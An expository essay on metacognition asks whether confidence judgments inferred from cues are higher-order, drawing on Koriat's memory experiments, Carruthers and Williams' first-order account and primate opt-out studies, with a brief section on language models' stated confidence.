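# Whether knowledge judgments inferred from cues count as higher-order

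## Three questions about a confidence judgment: its subject matter, its basis and its use

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, as when a student decides that she has understood a chapter, or a man wonders whether he locked the door and goes back to check. Much of the research concerns knowledge judgments, in which people say whether they know something, whether they will remember it later, or whether the answer they just gave was right. Psychologists have tested these judgments since the 1960s and found people fairly good at them, but agree less on what kind of judgments they are. "I know this one" sounds like a report on the speaker's own mind. But if the speaker inferred it from cues, such as how familiar the question sounded, it may only be an estimate of how easy the question is, phrased in the first person.

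Suppose a quiz show host asks a contestant for the capital of Australia. She cannot recall the name, but she is sure it isn't Sydney, and the letter C keeps coming to mind. The host offers to show her four cities and asks how likely she is to recognize the right one. She says 70%. Blind guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so she is claiming that she would do better than chance.

She is in much the same position as a participant in the standard experiment on the subject, which the psychologist J. T. Hart introduced in 1965. *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) describes the steps. Participants first try to recall a one-word answer. If they fail, they judge whether they know it well enough to pick it out from wrong answers, and then they take the multiple-choice test. Their judgments predict their success, with correlations that are reliable though not very high.

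We can ask three separate questions about the contestant's 70% confidence judgment: what it is about, what it is based on and how she uses it. For example, a forecast of rain is about rain, but it may be based on an air pressure reading, and people use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### What the judgment is about

A first-order representation is about the world or a task. A higher-order representation (or metarepresentation) is about a mental state, whether one's own or someone else's. The distinction depends only on content, so even a very sophisticated thought about chess is first-order. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) give the example of someone comparing two lines on a screen. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, while the thought that one is uncertain whether it is longer is higher-order. Neuroscientists use a similar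 definition. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) describe higher-order representations as brain states that are about the brain's first-order states and carry information about them, such as how noisy or reliable they are.

The quiz show supplies pairs of its own:

| First-order: about the question or the world | Higher-order: about a mind |
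|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | I believe that the capital is Canberra. |
| This question is hard. | I do not know this. |
| Most people can pick this city from a list. | The name is somewhere in my memory. |

The 70% judgment is harder to classify. It predicts that the contestant will pick the right city, an event the whole audience can watch. The word "I" doesn't show that the judgment is about her mind, since "I am standing on the left" is about her but not her mind. She may mean that the name is in her memory and that she should recognize it when she sees it, which would make the judgment higher-order. Or she may mean that capitals are well known and that people usually get them right from a list of four. In that case the judgment is first-order, and a stranger in the audience could have given the same number.

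The laboratory definitions leave the same gap. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) define a feeling-of-knowing judgment as a judgment on whether an item that one cannot now recall "is known and/or will be remembered" on a later test. The first part of this definition describes the person's memory, while the second predicts test performance. Their judgment of learning, which people make during or after study, is also a prediction, about how they will later do on items they can recall now. Our contestant would have made one if she had spent the previous evening studying a list of capitals and guessing which she would remember.

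Experimenters score feelings of knowing and judgments of learning in the same way, by comparing them with what the person later gets right. A good score shows that the forecast was accurate, but not what the person was thinking about when she made it. What she was thinking about may also differ between the two kinds of judgment. Nelson and Narens report that the two do not correlate highly, and they suspect that each draws on somewhat different aspects of memory.

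### What the judgment rests on

On the oldest account, the contestant has direct access to her memory. Hart proposed a monitor in the mind that detects whether an item is in storage before any attempt to retrieve it. Koriat compares this to a computer that looks up a file name in its directory without opening the file. Such a monitor could detect that "Canberra" is stored even while the contestant fails to retrieve it. Koriat and Helstrup explain in *Metacognitive aspects of memory* that a learner with direct access would check how strong a memory was while studying and stop once it was strong enough. The account is attractive because people's judgments about their memories would be accurate for a simple reason, that they can inspect those memories directly.

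The rival account is that people infer from cues whether they know something. The contestant cannot inspect her memory, but the question sounds familiar, a letter of the answer came to mind quickly, and she did well in geography at school. Koriat (2012), in *The subjective confidence in one's knowledge and judgements*, divides such evidence into two sorts. Beliefs, like the one about her schooling, enter into a deliberate weighing of reasons. Cues from experience, such as the speed with which something comes to mind, work automatically and without the person's awareness, and they produce a bare feeling that she knows. The inferential account has gained support in memory research, in part through Koriat's experiments.

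The contestant cannot tell by introspection which account is right. Because she is unaware of the inference, its result strikes her much as a perception would, and Koriat grants that metacognitive feelings feel most like what the direct-access account would predict. Both accounts therefore predict her conviction that she "just knows." Psychologists long took this feeling at face value. Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, notes that they tended to distinguish it from educated guesses about tomorrow's rain or the next election, as though it involved no guessing.

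### What the judgment does, and a second meaning of "higher-order"

A contestant who feels that she knows the answer will press the buzzer or ask for more time, while one who doesn't will pass. Nelson and Narens draw the comparison with television quizzes such as *Jeopardy!*, where players must signal that they can answer before they have the answer. People do this fairly well, since judging whether they will be able to recall a fact takes them less time than recalling it. The feeling also affects how long they search. Before giving up without an answer, people usually search longer when their feeling of knowing is stronger. If they do find an answer, they also consult their confidence to decide whether to give it.

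A confidence judgment's basis and use can differ considerably in character. According to *The Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 2000), automatic processes outside awareness produce the feeling of knowing, and once it is conscious the person can act on it deliberately.

Nelson and Narens split thinking into two levels. The object level does the work of learning and remembering. The meta level receives information about that work, which they call monitoring, and starts, continues or stops it, which they call control. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The meta level contains a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Two department heads who discuss each other's departments would not form a meta level and an object level, since neither is above the other.

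Talk of levels gives "higher-order" a second meaning. A process that controls another is higher than it in a chain of command, but this does not make it a representation of the process below. Attention is the example that Carruthers and Williams use. It controls perception, and nobody regards it as a thought about perception. Two remarks by the contestant show the difference:

- "I'll pass. This question is too hard."
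- "I'll pass. I don't know this."

Both reasons can stop the search, so they play the same role in control, but only "I don't know this" is about her mind. A thought can also be about her mind without controlling anything. On the way home, for example, she may think, "I used to know that." Nelson and Narens sketch a mechanism of this sort, which collects information about a system but cannot affect it.

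The two properties are easy to confuse because people describe their own choices in mental terms. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, gives the example of a memory test that people may decline. Afterwards someone might explain that she took the test whenever she could recall what had been on the screen. But she may have followed a simpler rule, "take the test if X was on the screen", where X is whatever her memory image shows. Only her explanation mentions recalling, but both lead to the same choices. Carruthers therefore proposes dropping the word "metacognition" in this debate and using "executive" for processes of control and "metarepresentational" for those in which a thought is about a thought.

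In Nelson and Narens's scheme, the meta level has both properties, since it controls the object level and models it. They justify the model by citing a result from control theory (Conant and Ashby, 1970) that a system needs a model of a changing process to steer it toward a goal. If the contestant's feeling of knowing belongs to a model of her memory, it is higher-order in content too. But a familiar-sounding question and a stray letter provide little information for a model of anything, and this is where the disagreement begins. Koriat and Helstrup, who keep the two levels as a useful rough distinction, concede that it is often hard to say which level a given process belongs to.

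### The disputed argument

The case for a first-order reading can be set out in three lines.

1. The contestant's judgment rests on cues, such as the familiarity of the question and the speed with which a letter came to mind.
2. These cues are not mental states represented as such. She responds to the familiarity without thinking of it as a state of her own memory.
3. Therefore her judgment is first-order. It is an estimate about the question, and her memory is not its subject.

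This reconstruction goes further than some of its sources do. In *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, Spatan (2024) reports that the main published argument is based on animals. Other species seem to have feelings of uncertainty, but metacognition looks too complex for them, so the argument concludes that these feelings cannot be metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams apply their first-order account to the decision to skip a hard trial, in both monkeys and humans, but they treat a spoken report of confidence as metacognitive. On their view, then, the contestant's pressing the buzzer and her announcing "70%" might need different explanations.

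Line 1 is mostly uncontested. Spatan notes that writers who deny that such feelings are metacognitive also accept that the feelings typically come from cues like familiarity and fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. Two steps remain open to challenge.

One is line 2, which depends heavily on the words "as such". Carruthers and Williams describe someone who sees a shadowy shape in the forest and thinks that it might be dangerous. The shape is a bear, so the person is thinking about a bear without thinking of it as one. Perhaps the contestant likewise keeps track of the state of her memory without using the concept of memory. If so, line 2 is either false or requires more than a higher-order representation needs. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, defends a middle position, on which such feelings are less than a conceptual thought about one's own mind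 but more than merely first-order. Definitions of the field also support both sides. According to Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, some researchers use "metacognition" to mean "knowing what one knows", while others mean a broader set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity. A defender of line 2 can answer that monitoring doesn't require representing mental states as such. As Carruthers and Williams point out, the brain constantly checks unattended sights and memories for anything relevant, but it checks what they are of and need not represent them as sights or memories.

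The other open step is from lines 1 and 2 to line 3, which assumes that a judgment cannot be about a mental state unless something in its basis already represents one. Rain forecasts seem to be a counterexample, because a forecast based on air pressure is still about rain. Similarly, the contestant could start from cues that represent nothing mental and reach a judgment about her memory. The defender replies that the forecaster has a concept of rain and takes the falling pressure as a sign of it, and that the contestant likewise needs something beyond the cues to connect them to her memory.

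These challenges are independent. Someone could accept that the cues represent nothing mental and still hold that the finished judgment does.

### A language model that says it is 70% sure

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, will also give a figure such as 70% when a user asks how sure it is of an answer. The user wants to know whether this model got this answer right. If the figure is an estimate of how hard such questions are in general, it will often be useful, but a different model, or a person who had only read the question, could have supplied it. It would mislead most where the model's knowledge is unusual, such as on an obscure fact that it learned well or a commonplace one that it never picked up. A figure that tracked the model's own knowledge would differ between two models with different training, even on the same question. Finding out that a model had inferred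 its figure from cues would not show whether the figure tracked the model's knowledge or only the difficulty of the question. The difference matters to a developer who has a model search the web whenever its confidence drops below a threshold. If the figure follows only general difficulty, the model will look up hard facts that it already has and answer easy questions wrongly without checking.

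## Koriat's account: people infer what they know from cues

Much of the evidence that people infer what they know comes from experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat at the University of Haifa. Koriat argued against the direct-access view, which had good arguments for it.

### The case for direct access

Hart's memory monitor would be useful because it would help the quiz contestant decide whether to keep searching for the name or look it up. Koriat (1993) points out in *How Do We Know That We Know?* that it would also explain how she can be convinced that she knows a name she cannot produce, since the monitor would still work when something blocked retrieval.

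The best evidence for a monitor was the accuracy of feelings of knowing, which is hard to explain unless people can detect the missing answer in some way. Psychologists explained judgments of learning similarly. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, quotes Cohen, Sandler and Keglevich, who held that the words in a list leave memories of different strengths, and that people detect these differences and use them to predict what they will recall. Since strength also affects recall, the predictions should be roughly right.

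Koriat's first objection was that experimenters had built the direct-access view into their methods. Suppose an experimenter asks for the tiny principality between France and Spain. If the participant says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If she says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely she is to recognize the right answer. But she may believe she has just given it. Her confidence is then about Liechtenstein, and scoring it as a feeling about Andorra makes sense only if some part of her is tracking Andorra regardless of what she said.

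Further evidence suggested that the feeling depends on things other than the stored answer. People report stronger feelings of knowing after giving a wrong answer than after giving none. Reder, and later Schwartz and Metcalfe, found that showing people some words from a question in advance raised their feelings of knowing, while showing them the answer in advance generally did not. A monitor that searches memory for the answer should show the opposite pattern.

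### From fragments to a feeling

Koriat's alternative, the accessibility model, has no separate monitor. The feeling of knowing is a by-product of trying to remember:

1. The question starts a search of memory.
2. Even if the search fails, it usually turns up fragments, such as a first letter, a related name or a memory of having once read the answer. Some belong to the right answer and others to its neighbors in memory.
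3. The person cannot directly tell which fragments are correct, but does register how much came to mind and how easily.
4. The more that comes up, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing.
5. The feeling is usually accurate because most of what comes up is correct.

The last step explains the accuracy of these judgments without a monitor. Suppose someone predicts that she will answer a question correctly later whenever any answer comes to mind now. Out of 100 questions, 60 bring an answer to mind, and 50 of those answers are right. If the same answers come to mind on the later test, 90 of her 100 predictions will be correct: the 50 for questions she gets right and the 40 for questions where no answer comes to mind either time. She doesn't know which of her 60 answers are wrong, but her predictions are mostly correct because most of the answers she remembers are right.

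The model also implies that when a question brings many wrong fragments to mind, people will feel that they know the answer even though they don't.

### What wrong fragments do to the feeling

To test this, Koriat needed a task in which he could count the fragments. Thirty students each completed 40 trials. In each trial, they saw a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second, then spent 18 seconds naming ink colors so that they could not rehearse it. They then reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled the points for that trial, so the students had a reason to leave out guesses. Finally, they estimated their chances, from 0 to 100, of picking the string out of eight options, then took that test.

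Koriat asked for the estimate on every trial, including those on which the student had recalled the whole string. Both the estimates and the test results mostly rose with the number of letters reported, whether or not the letters were right:

| Letters reported | Mean estimate of chances | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

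Students were more confident when they had reported more letters, even if the letters were wrong. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, students who had reported more wrong letters were more confident in 19 of 20 comparisons. Confidence correlated .76 with the number of wrong letters and .83 with the number of correct letters. But wrong letters went with worse performance on the test (−.52) and correct letters with better performance (.61). If students had judged their knowledge by inspecting the stored string, their confidence should have tracked their test performance. On two trials, students reported all four letters of the previous string by mistake, and their average estimate was 90%.

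Wrong letters made feelings of knowing only slightly less accurate overall, because 89% of the reported letters were correct. Students with better memories also had more accurate feelings of knowing, as the model predicts. The correlation between feeling and test result was .67 for the half of the group with better memories and .40 for the other half.

Koriat then asked whether the students knew anything about their memories beyond what they had retrieved. He compared their estimates with a count of the letters they had reported. The count predicted the test results about as well as the estimates did (correlations of .33 and .34). He concluded that the students had no privileged access to the stored string. An observer could predict their results as well as they could, but only because they had said their letters aloud. Nelson and Narens had found that observers who could only watch a person's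 face and timing predicted less well than the person did. Koriat attributed this difference to the retrieved fragments, which only the person could use.

The students had some sense of their errors. When they reported four letters, their estimates averaged 89% if all were right and 82% if some were wrong. A second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, suggests why. Correct letters came to mind faster, and students were more confident after fast reports (43%) than after slow ones (39%), even when the number of letters was the same. They could have been using speed as a sign of correctness.

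The third experiment used meanings instead of letters. Another 24 students learned Hebrew translations of invented words that the experimenter called Somali. When they could not recall a translation, they could say whether its meaning was good or bad, or abstain. They put their chances of recognizing it at 50% when their good-or-bad judgment was right and 47% when it was wrong, but only 35% when they abstained. Again, having something come to mind mattered more than its being correct. But this time the feeling hardly predicted recognition. Students recognized 61% of the words they felt surer about and 57% of the others. So the third experiment supports Koriat's account of what produces the feeling, but it doesn't help explain why the feeling is usually accurate.

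These results are mostly correlational, since Koriat measured the fragments but did not manipulate them. They also do not rule out other cues, such as familiarity with the question, which Reder and others favor and which may matter first. In later work, Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot found signs that familiarity sets the feeling of knowing at the start of a search, and that fragments influence it later if the question was familiar enough.

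### Cues for what one will remember

In the 1997 paper Koriat extended the approach to judgments of learning and sorted the cues into three kinds:

- **Intrinsic cues** are features of the material that make it look easy or hard. "Cow–milk" looks easier to remember as a pair than "citizen–fox".
- **Extrinsic cues** are the conditions of study, such as how often or how long a pair appeared, and the learner's own methods, such as forming a mental image.
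- **Mnemonic cues** come from the learner's experience with the item, such as how easily it came to mind or whether she recalled it on the last test.

Intrinsic and extrinsic cues can affect a judgment in two ways. The learner may apply a belief, such as that she should remember a pair because she saw it twice. Or seeing it twice may make the pair easier to process, and this ease may raise her confidence without her thinking about repetition.

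Koriat found that extra study raised students' recall more than it raised their predictions of recall. If learners could read the strength of their memories directly, the two should have risen by about the same amount. In the first of four experiments, students studied 50 word pairs and predicted their recall of each. When one group studied the same list a second time, recall rose by 30 percentage points but predictions rose by only 16. Yet the students overestimated the effect of difficulty, predicting that they would recall 35 points more of the easy pairs than of the hard ones when the actual gap was 29. In another experiment, showing students some pairs for eight seconds instead of two raised recall by 10 points and predictions by 4.

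A defender of direct access could reply that people read the strength of their memories correctly but are bad at turning it into percentages. That might explain why predictions are all too low, but not why the same students would discount practice and not difficulty.

The second experiment shows how the cues change with practice. Twenty-four students studied and recalled the same 70 pairs four times. Koriat also swapped the students' predictions, to see how well one student's predictions would forecast another's recall. The correlations changed as follows:

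| Correlation between | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A student's predictions and her own recall | .66 | .89 |
| A student's predictions and how related the words were | .93 | .73 |
| Another student's predictions and her recall | .63 | .58 |
| Different students' predictions | .63 | .43 |

In the first round, a stranger's predictions forecast a student's recall almost as well as her own did. Her predictions therefore reflected little that was specific to her memory, and she could have made them from the word pairs alone. By the fourth round, her own predictions were much more accurate than a stranger's. Koriat attributes the change to a shift from intrinsic to mnemonic cues, especially the student's memory of which pairs she had just recalled. In the later rounds, predictions were more closely related to recall on the previous test (.97) than on the next one (.92). Koriat could not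 rule out that students used one mnemonic cue throughout and only what influenced it changed. Koriat and Ackerman later compared people's judgments of themselves and of others more directly.

These numbers matter for whether judgments of learning are higher-order, because the term covers predictions from both rounds. A first-round prediction could easily be an estimate of how hard the pair is, whereas a fourth-round prediction carries information about one person's memory, so it is at least a better candidate for a judgment about that memory.

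### Reasoned judgments and feelings

Koriat calls a judgment information-based if the person reasons her way to it, and experience-based if it rests on a feeling. A student choosing which exam questions to answer makes an information-based judgment when she considers how long she spent on each topic and how recently she reviewed it. Koriat treats this as ordinary reasoning, much like reasoning about whether a friend is in her office. People tend to express the result as "I ought to know this."

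In an experience-based judgment, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue, the inference is unconscious. The fragments that come to mind make the person feel that she knows the name, without her thinking, "Many fragments are coming to mind, so I must know it." Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, suggests that only some questions produce such a feeling. People can estimate their chances of picking out the width of the Nile at its widest point, but they are unlikely to feel that the number is on the tip of their tongue.

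Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008) report that the two processes can have opposite effects on a judgment. For example, when the experimenter controlled study time, students gave slightly higher predictions for pairs they had seen for longer, as one would expect if they believed that more study helps. But when learners set their own pace, Koriat found that they were less confident about the items they had spent longer on, because they took the effort an item required as a sign that it was difficult.

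An experiment by Narens, Jameson and Lee, which Koriat describes in the 1997 paper, provides some evidence that the inference can be unconscious. They flashed words too briefly for people to notice, which raised people's predictions that they would remember the words but did not improve their final recall. Beliefs can mislead people too. Begg and colleagues found that people expected to remember more after picturing two things interacting than after picturing them separately, though in that study the method made no difference to how much they remembered.

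Once the feeling is conscious, people rely on it heavily. Koriat and Goldsmith had students answer general-knowledge questions and then choose which answers to submit for a payoff that rewarded accuracy. The correlation between a student's confidence in an answer and the decision to submit it was .97 for answers the student had recalled and .93 for answers chosen from a list. In another experiment, people followed their confidence even when it poorly predicted which answers were right. Koriat points out that a person can also set a conscious feeling aside if she suspects that something irrelevant caused it, whereas unconscious influences can affect behavior directly.

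### Confidence in popular wrong answers

Koriat's later self-consistency model (2012) concerns people's confidence in an answer they have already chosen. A person asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra thinks of several considerations, such as Sydney's size or a news report from Canberra. She picks the answer most of them support, and her confidence depends on how strongly they agree. Koriat assumes that people draw their considerations from much the same pool, because they have had similar experiences.

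Suppose 70% of the considerations in the shared pool favor Sydney, and each person draws seven at random. About 87% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 5.2 of their seven considerations will support that choice. The 13% who choose Canberra will have an average of only 4.3 in support. So people who wrongly choose Sydney will, on average, be more confident than those who correctly choose Canberra.

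Koriat found this pattern for general-knowledge questions and several other kinds of judgment. People were more confident in the answer that most people chose, whether it was right or wrong. He had already seen signs of this in a 1976 experiment, described in the 1993 paper, in which people guessed which foreign words matched a pair of English opposites. Higher confidence went with correct answers on items that most people got right, and with wrong answers on items that most people got wrong. As with the letters, confidence is usually accurate only because what comes to mind is usually correct.

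The model makes a first-order reading more tempting. The considerations and the conclusion that Sydney is the capital are all about cities. How much the considerations agree is a fact about the person's thinking, but it could determine how confident she is in that conclusion without her having any thought about her own mind.

### Combining cues, and acting on them

Psychologists still use the 1997 framework, and some have recently studied how people combine several cues. Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026) write in *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* that people generally add the cues up when they predict their own recall. They expect to remember concrete words better than abstract ones and emotional words better than neutral ones, and they expect to remember words that are both concrete and emotional best of all. In an earlier experiment by Undorf and colleagues,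 about three-quarters of participants followed this pattern.

Schulz and colleagues tested whether people also combine cues when they decide what to study again. In their first experiment, 55 students saw 60 words and chose about half to restudy. The words' concreteness and emotionality both affected their choices. The second experiment varied the font and how common the words were. Half of the participants predicted their recall, and the other half chose words to restudy. Only one of the two cues affected choices in the group as a whole. Most individuals used both, but some preferred words that tend to get low predictions and others preferred words that tend to get high ones. The cues also affected choices less than predictions.

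This complicates the view that judgments about memory control study. Two learners may judge a word equally hard to remember, but one may restudy it while the other decides it isn't worth the effort. A learner's choices are therefore a poor guide to what she judged, let alone to whether the judgment was about her memory. Combining cues doesn't show that a judgment is higher-order either. Anyone who reads a word can notice its concreteness and font, and could combine them to estimate how memorable the word is for people in general.

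### What Koriat commits to

Koriat clearly holds that knowledge judgments rest on cues. It is less clear what he takes them to be about. The model allows two versions of the contestant's inference:

- "A lot is coming to mind, so the name is probably in my memory."
- "A lot is coming to mind, so I'll probably get this right."

The first version starts from a cue but reaches a conclusion about her memory, while the second never refers to memory. She could learn such a rule from past successes and failures, much as researchers train language models to predict their own accuracy.

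When Koriat describes metacognition in general, he favors the first version. Koriat (2015) writes that metacognitive processes "take one's own cognitive operations as their object". In *Metacognition and Consciousness*, he describes monitoring as people reflecting on their own cognitive and memory processes. The 1993 paper describes the feeling of knowing in similar terms, with people using cues to work out how likely it is that the answer is still in memory. Reasoned judgments fit the first version best. In one of Koriat's examples, a man remembers introducing a woman to a friend and concludes that he must once have known her name. His conclusion is about his own past knowledge, although he reached it by inference.

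Other passages fit the second version. Koriat compares the feeling of knowing to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People use this heuristic for many questions that are not about their own memories. He also says that the cues behind the feeling do not depend on the content of what comes to mind, and that intuitive feelings lack any articulate content of their own. Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote that the information-processing system engages in "a self-reflective inspection of its own operation", which seems to favor the higher-order reading, but they qualified the phrase with "so to speak".

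In the 1994 chapter, Koriat describes spending a day trying to recall the author of a book on thinking. He was sure that the name contained a W and an N, and perhaps an S. When a friend suggested Wason, Koriat knew at once that this was not the name, but realized that the letters had come from it. He later remembered the right name, McKellar, which contains none of those letters. Koriat concludes that his strong feeling of knowing "about McKellar" came from fragments of "Wason". So he accepts that a feeling can come from one thing and be about another. By the same reasoning, a feeling that comes from a few recalled letters could be about the state of one's memory.

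Koriat does not argue that the feeling of knowing is higher-order. He often describes it as a sense that the answer is "there", which sounds like a claim about memory, but his model would make the same predictions if the feeling were only an expectation of success. His experiments don't distinguish the two. In the letter-string experiment, students estimated their chances of picking the right string out of eight, and they could have done this by thinking about their memories or by expecting to do well whenever several letters came to mind.

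## The view that cue-based confidence is a first-order estimate

Koriat's experiments do not settle the question, but the philosopher Peter Carruthers has long argued that the feeling of knowing and similar feelings are first-order. He and the psychologist David Williams argue that a quiz contestant who passes because she feels unsure is responding to an estimate of how an attempt would turn out. Much of their evidence comes from monkeys, which also pass on hard questions when given the option but cannot explain why.

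### Controlling a thought without thinking about it

The account relies on defining "higher-order" by content. A monkey's decision to skip a trial could depend on its uncertainty without being about it, just as it could depend on attention or perception without being about them. Psychologists who credit monkeys with metacognition often say that monkeys need not think of their uncertainty as uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams see only two ways to interpret this claim. The monkey might perceive its uncertainty much as it perceives a color, without having a concept of it. Or it might think about its uncertainty without recognizing what it is, like a person who takes a bear for a dangerous shape. Either way, the monkey must represent a mental state, because seeing a color without a concept of it is still representing the color. Evidence that a monkey's choices are flexible and under its control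 is therefore not enough to show metacognition.

### Monkeys that skip hard trials

In the standard opt-out experiment, an animal does a task that the experimenter can make easier or harder, and it may skip any trial. Spatan describes an influential version by Smith, Shields and Washburn (2003), in which people and rhesus monkeys classified boxes of pixels as dense or sparse. A correct choice earned a reward, and a wrong one led to a time-out, a delay before the next trial. Participants could instead choose a star, which took them straight to the next trial with no reward or time-out. Both people and monkeys chose the star more often when a box was closer to the boundary between sparse and dense. The people said afterwards that they had chosen it when they felt uncertain.

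Early skeptics suggested that the monkeys had merely learned which boxes tended to bring time-outs. They had time to learn this, since monkeys typically need many hundreds of trials before they use such a response strategically, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman and colleagues therefore gave no feedback on individual trials. The monkeys received rewards and time-outs only after a whole set of trials, yet they still skipped the hardest ones. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain such results.

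Carruthers and Williams agree. They accept that monkeys make flexible decisions and dispute only what those decisions are about.

### Anticipating a time-out

When people decide without talking themselves through the options, Carruthers and Williams argue, they imagine each action, anticipate its likely outcome and feel attracted or put off. A monkey facing an ambiguous box could do the same:

1. It imagines choosing "dense", and then "sparse".
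2. It expects that either choice could easily end in a time-out.
3. Both choices therefore seem unattractive.
4. It knows that the star leads straight to the next trial, so it chooses the star.

None of these steps requires the monkey to think about its own mind. "This will probably end in a time-out" is a prediction about the next few seconds in the laboratory.

Carruthers and Williams give the same explanation for people, despite what people report. People constantly explain behavior by mental states, so someone asked why she chose the star will answer, correctly, that she was uncertain. But she may not have been aware of her uncertainty when she chose. Even if she was, that awareness may not have caused her choice. Psychologists have known since Nisbett and Wilson's work in 1977 that people are poor at telling which of their thoughts and feelings made them act.

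Monkeys make worse use of the opt-out response when a second task occupies their attention, which suggests that opting out takes more than the perceptual judgment itself. But Carruthers points out that imagining actions and their outcomes would take attention too, so the finding is compatible with both the higher-order and first-order views.

J. David Smith, Justin Couchman and Michael Beran, whose experiments provided much of this evidence, defend the metacognitive reading in *Animal metacognition* (2014). They hold that a mechanism that assesses the outputs of first-order processing is already second-order. It is second-order in the sense that it comes later and controls what happens next, but it could still be about the world. A shopper who adds up two remembered prices works from memories, but the total is an amount of money, not a fact about her memory.

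Smith and colleagues' reply is more persuasive if the mechanism registers something that the first-order impression leaves out. Two boxes might look equally dense to a monkey even though it barely glimpsed one of them. If it skips only that one, its choice depends on how good its impression was as well as on how dense the box looked. Information about the quality of its impression could be the start of a representation of its own perception. But the monkey might use that information only as a sign of trouble, as it could use a warning light.

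### Why capuchins keep guessing

Capuchin monkeys provided a test of the risk account. Beran, Smith and colleagues, in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, gave six capuchins two versions of the sparse-or-dense task. One version had an "uncertain" response for skipping difficult boxes, and the other had a "middle" response for boxes of intermediate density. The capuchins used "middle" effectively but rarely chose "uncertain", although wrong answers brought penalties. Macaques had used the uncertain response readily, so some researchers concluded that macaques but not capuchins are capable of metacognition.

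Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie proposed in 2012 that capuchins may simply be less sensitive to risk. Suppose that food has a value of 1 to a monkey, a time-out has a value of −0.5, and skipping has a value of 0. In a two-choice task, a blind guess earns food half the time, so its average value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the monkey should guess. With six options, the average value is 1/6 × 1 − 5/6 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the monkey should skip. The risk account therefore predicts that capuchins will start to skip once the average value of guessing is low enough.

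In *What are my chances*, monkeys searched for the largest of six items on a screen and could skip any trial. All the rhesus monkeys skipped the hardest trials, including monkeys that had never skipped before. Most capuchins sometimes skipped, though less often than the rhesus monkeys, so the prediction held to some extent. Carruthers and Williams regard a later six-item experiment, in which capuchins began to skip adaptively, as confirming it.

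The result undermines the claim that the two species differ in metacognition, since an animal may guess merely because guessing has a higher expected reward than skipping. But the prediction does not depend on what the monkey represents. An animal that thought "I don't know which is largest" would still have to decide whether to guess, and the same calculation of expected reward would apply.

### Memory tests and bets

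Experiments on memory seem to come closer to the contestant's situation. Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, asked them to pick it out from others. On some trials they could decline the test for a less preferred food. They declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten, and *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* notes that they stayed accurate at long delays when they could decline. Monkeys can also judge their memory for the order of pictures. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, they declined harder tests more often and were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

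Carruthers and Williams reply that such a monkey needs a memory but need not monitor it. It can take the test when it still has an image of the picture in mind and decline otherwise. They argue that responding differently with a memory than without one is just what having a memory normally involves.

They apply similar reasoning to confidence after an answer. Chimpanzees that had finished a memory test walked to a food dispenser before getting any feedback, and did so more often when they had answered correctly. To do this, a chimpanzee need only think that the picture it touched was on the screen. The same kind of thought could explain an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace let monkeys bet on their answers. The monkeys saw six pictures, tried to pick one of them out of nine, and then chose between a risky bet and a small guaranteed reward. They took the risky bet more often after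 correct answers.

Other findings make it harder to treat confidence as a direct effect of having a memory. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues in which the contrast of the pictures changed monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy. Temporarily deactivating certain frontal regions of the brain makes monkeys worse at judging their memories but not at remembering. Something other than the memory itself must therefore contribute to the judgment.

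The risk account can accommodate this better than the appeal to memory alone. An estimate of success could depend on its own part of the brain and could go wrong by relying on a misleading cue like contrast, much as Koriat's students relied on wrong letters. Hampton (2019) goes further, concluding from the wider research that some monkey metacognition appears to involve introspection of private mental states. The monkeys may well use information that no observer has, but it doesn't follow that they think of it as information about themselves.

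### Surprise, curiosity and the feeling of knowing

Carruthers (2017), in *Are epistemic emotions metacognitive?*, extends the first-order account to feelings that seem to be about one's own knowledge, including surprise, curiosity, uncertainty and the feeling of knowing. He argues that we should resist the persistent temptation to take these feelings to be about the mind of the person who has them. The feelings depend on the state of her knowledge but need not be about it.

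Curiosity shows how this could work. Someone curious about her new neighbors would probably say that she wants to know who they are, which describes a desire for knowledge. In their 2019 paper, Carruthers and Williams argue that her curiosity contains only the question "who are they?" Ignorance triggers the question and an answer ends it, but she doesn't have to think "I am ignorant" or "I want to know." They suspect that people describe curiosity in terms of knowledge because people have no basic concept of curiosity and must build one from simpler concepts such as wanting and thinking.

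Surprise works similarly in infants. After seeing an object apparently pass through a wall, ten-month-olds tend to bang it on a surface. If it seemed to float, they tend to drop it repeatedly. They act as though they were investigating the object, and few people would say that they were reflecting on their failed expectations.

The same explanation applies to animals that search for information. In one study, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, either in view of an ape or behind a barrier. Apes look into the tubes more often when they have not seen where the food went. An ape could do this because it has the question "where is the food?" in mind, without noticing that it doesn't know the answer.

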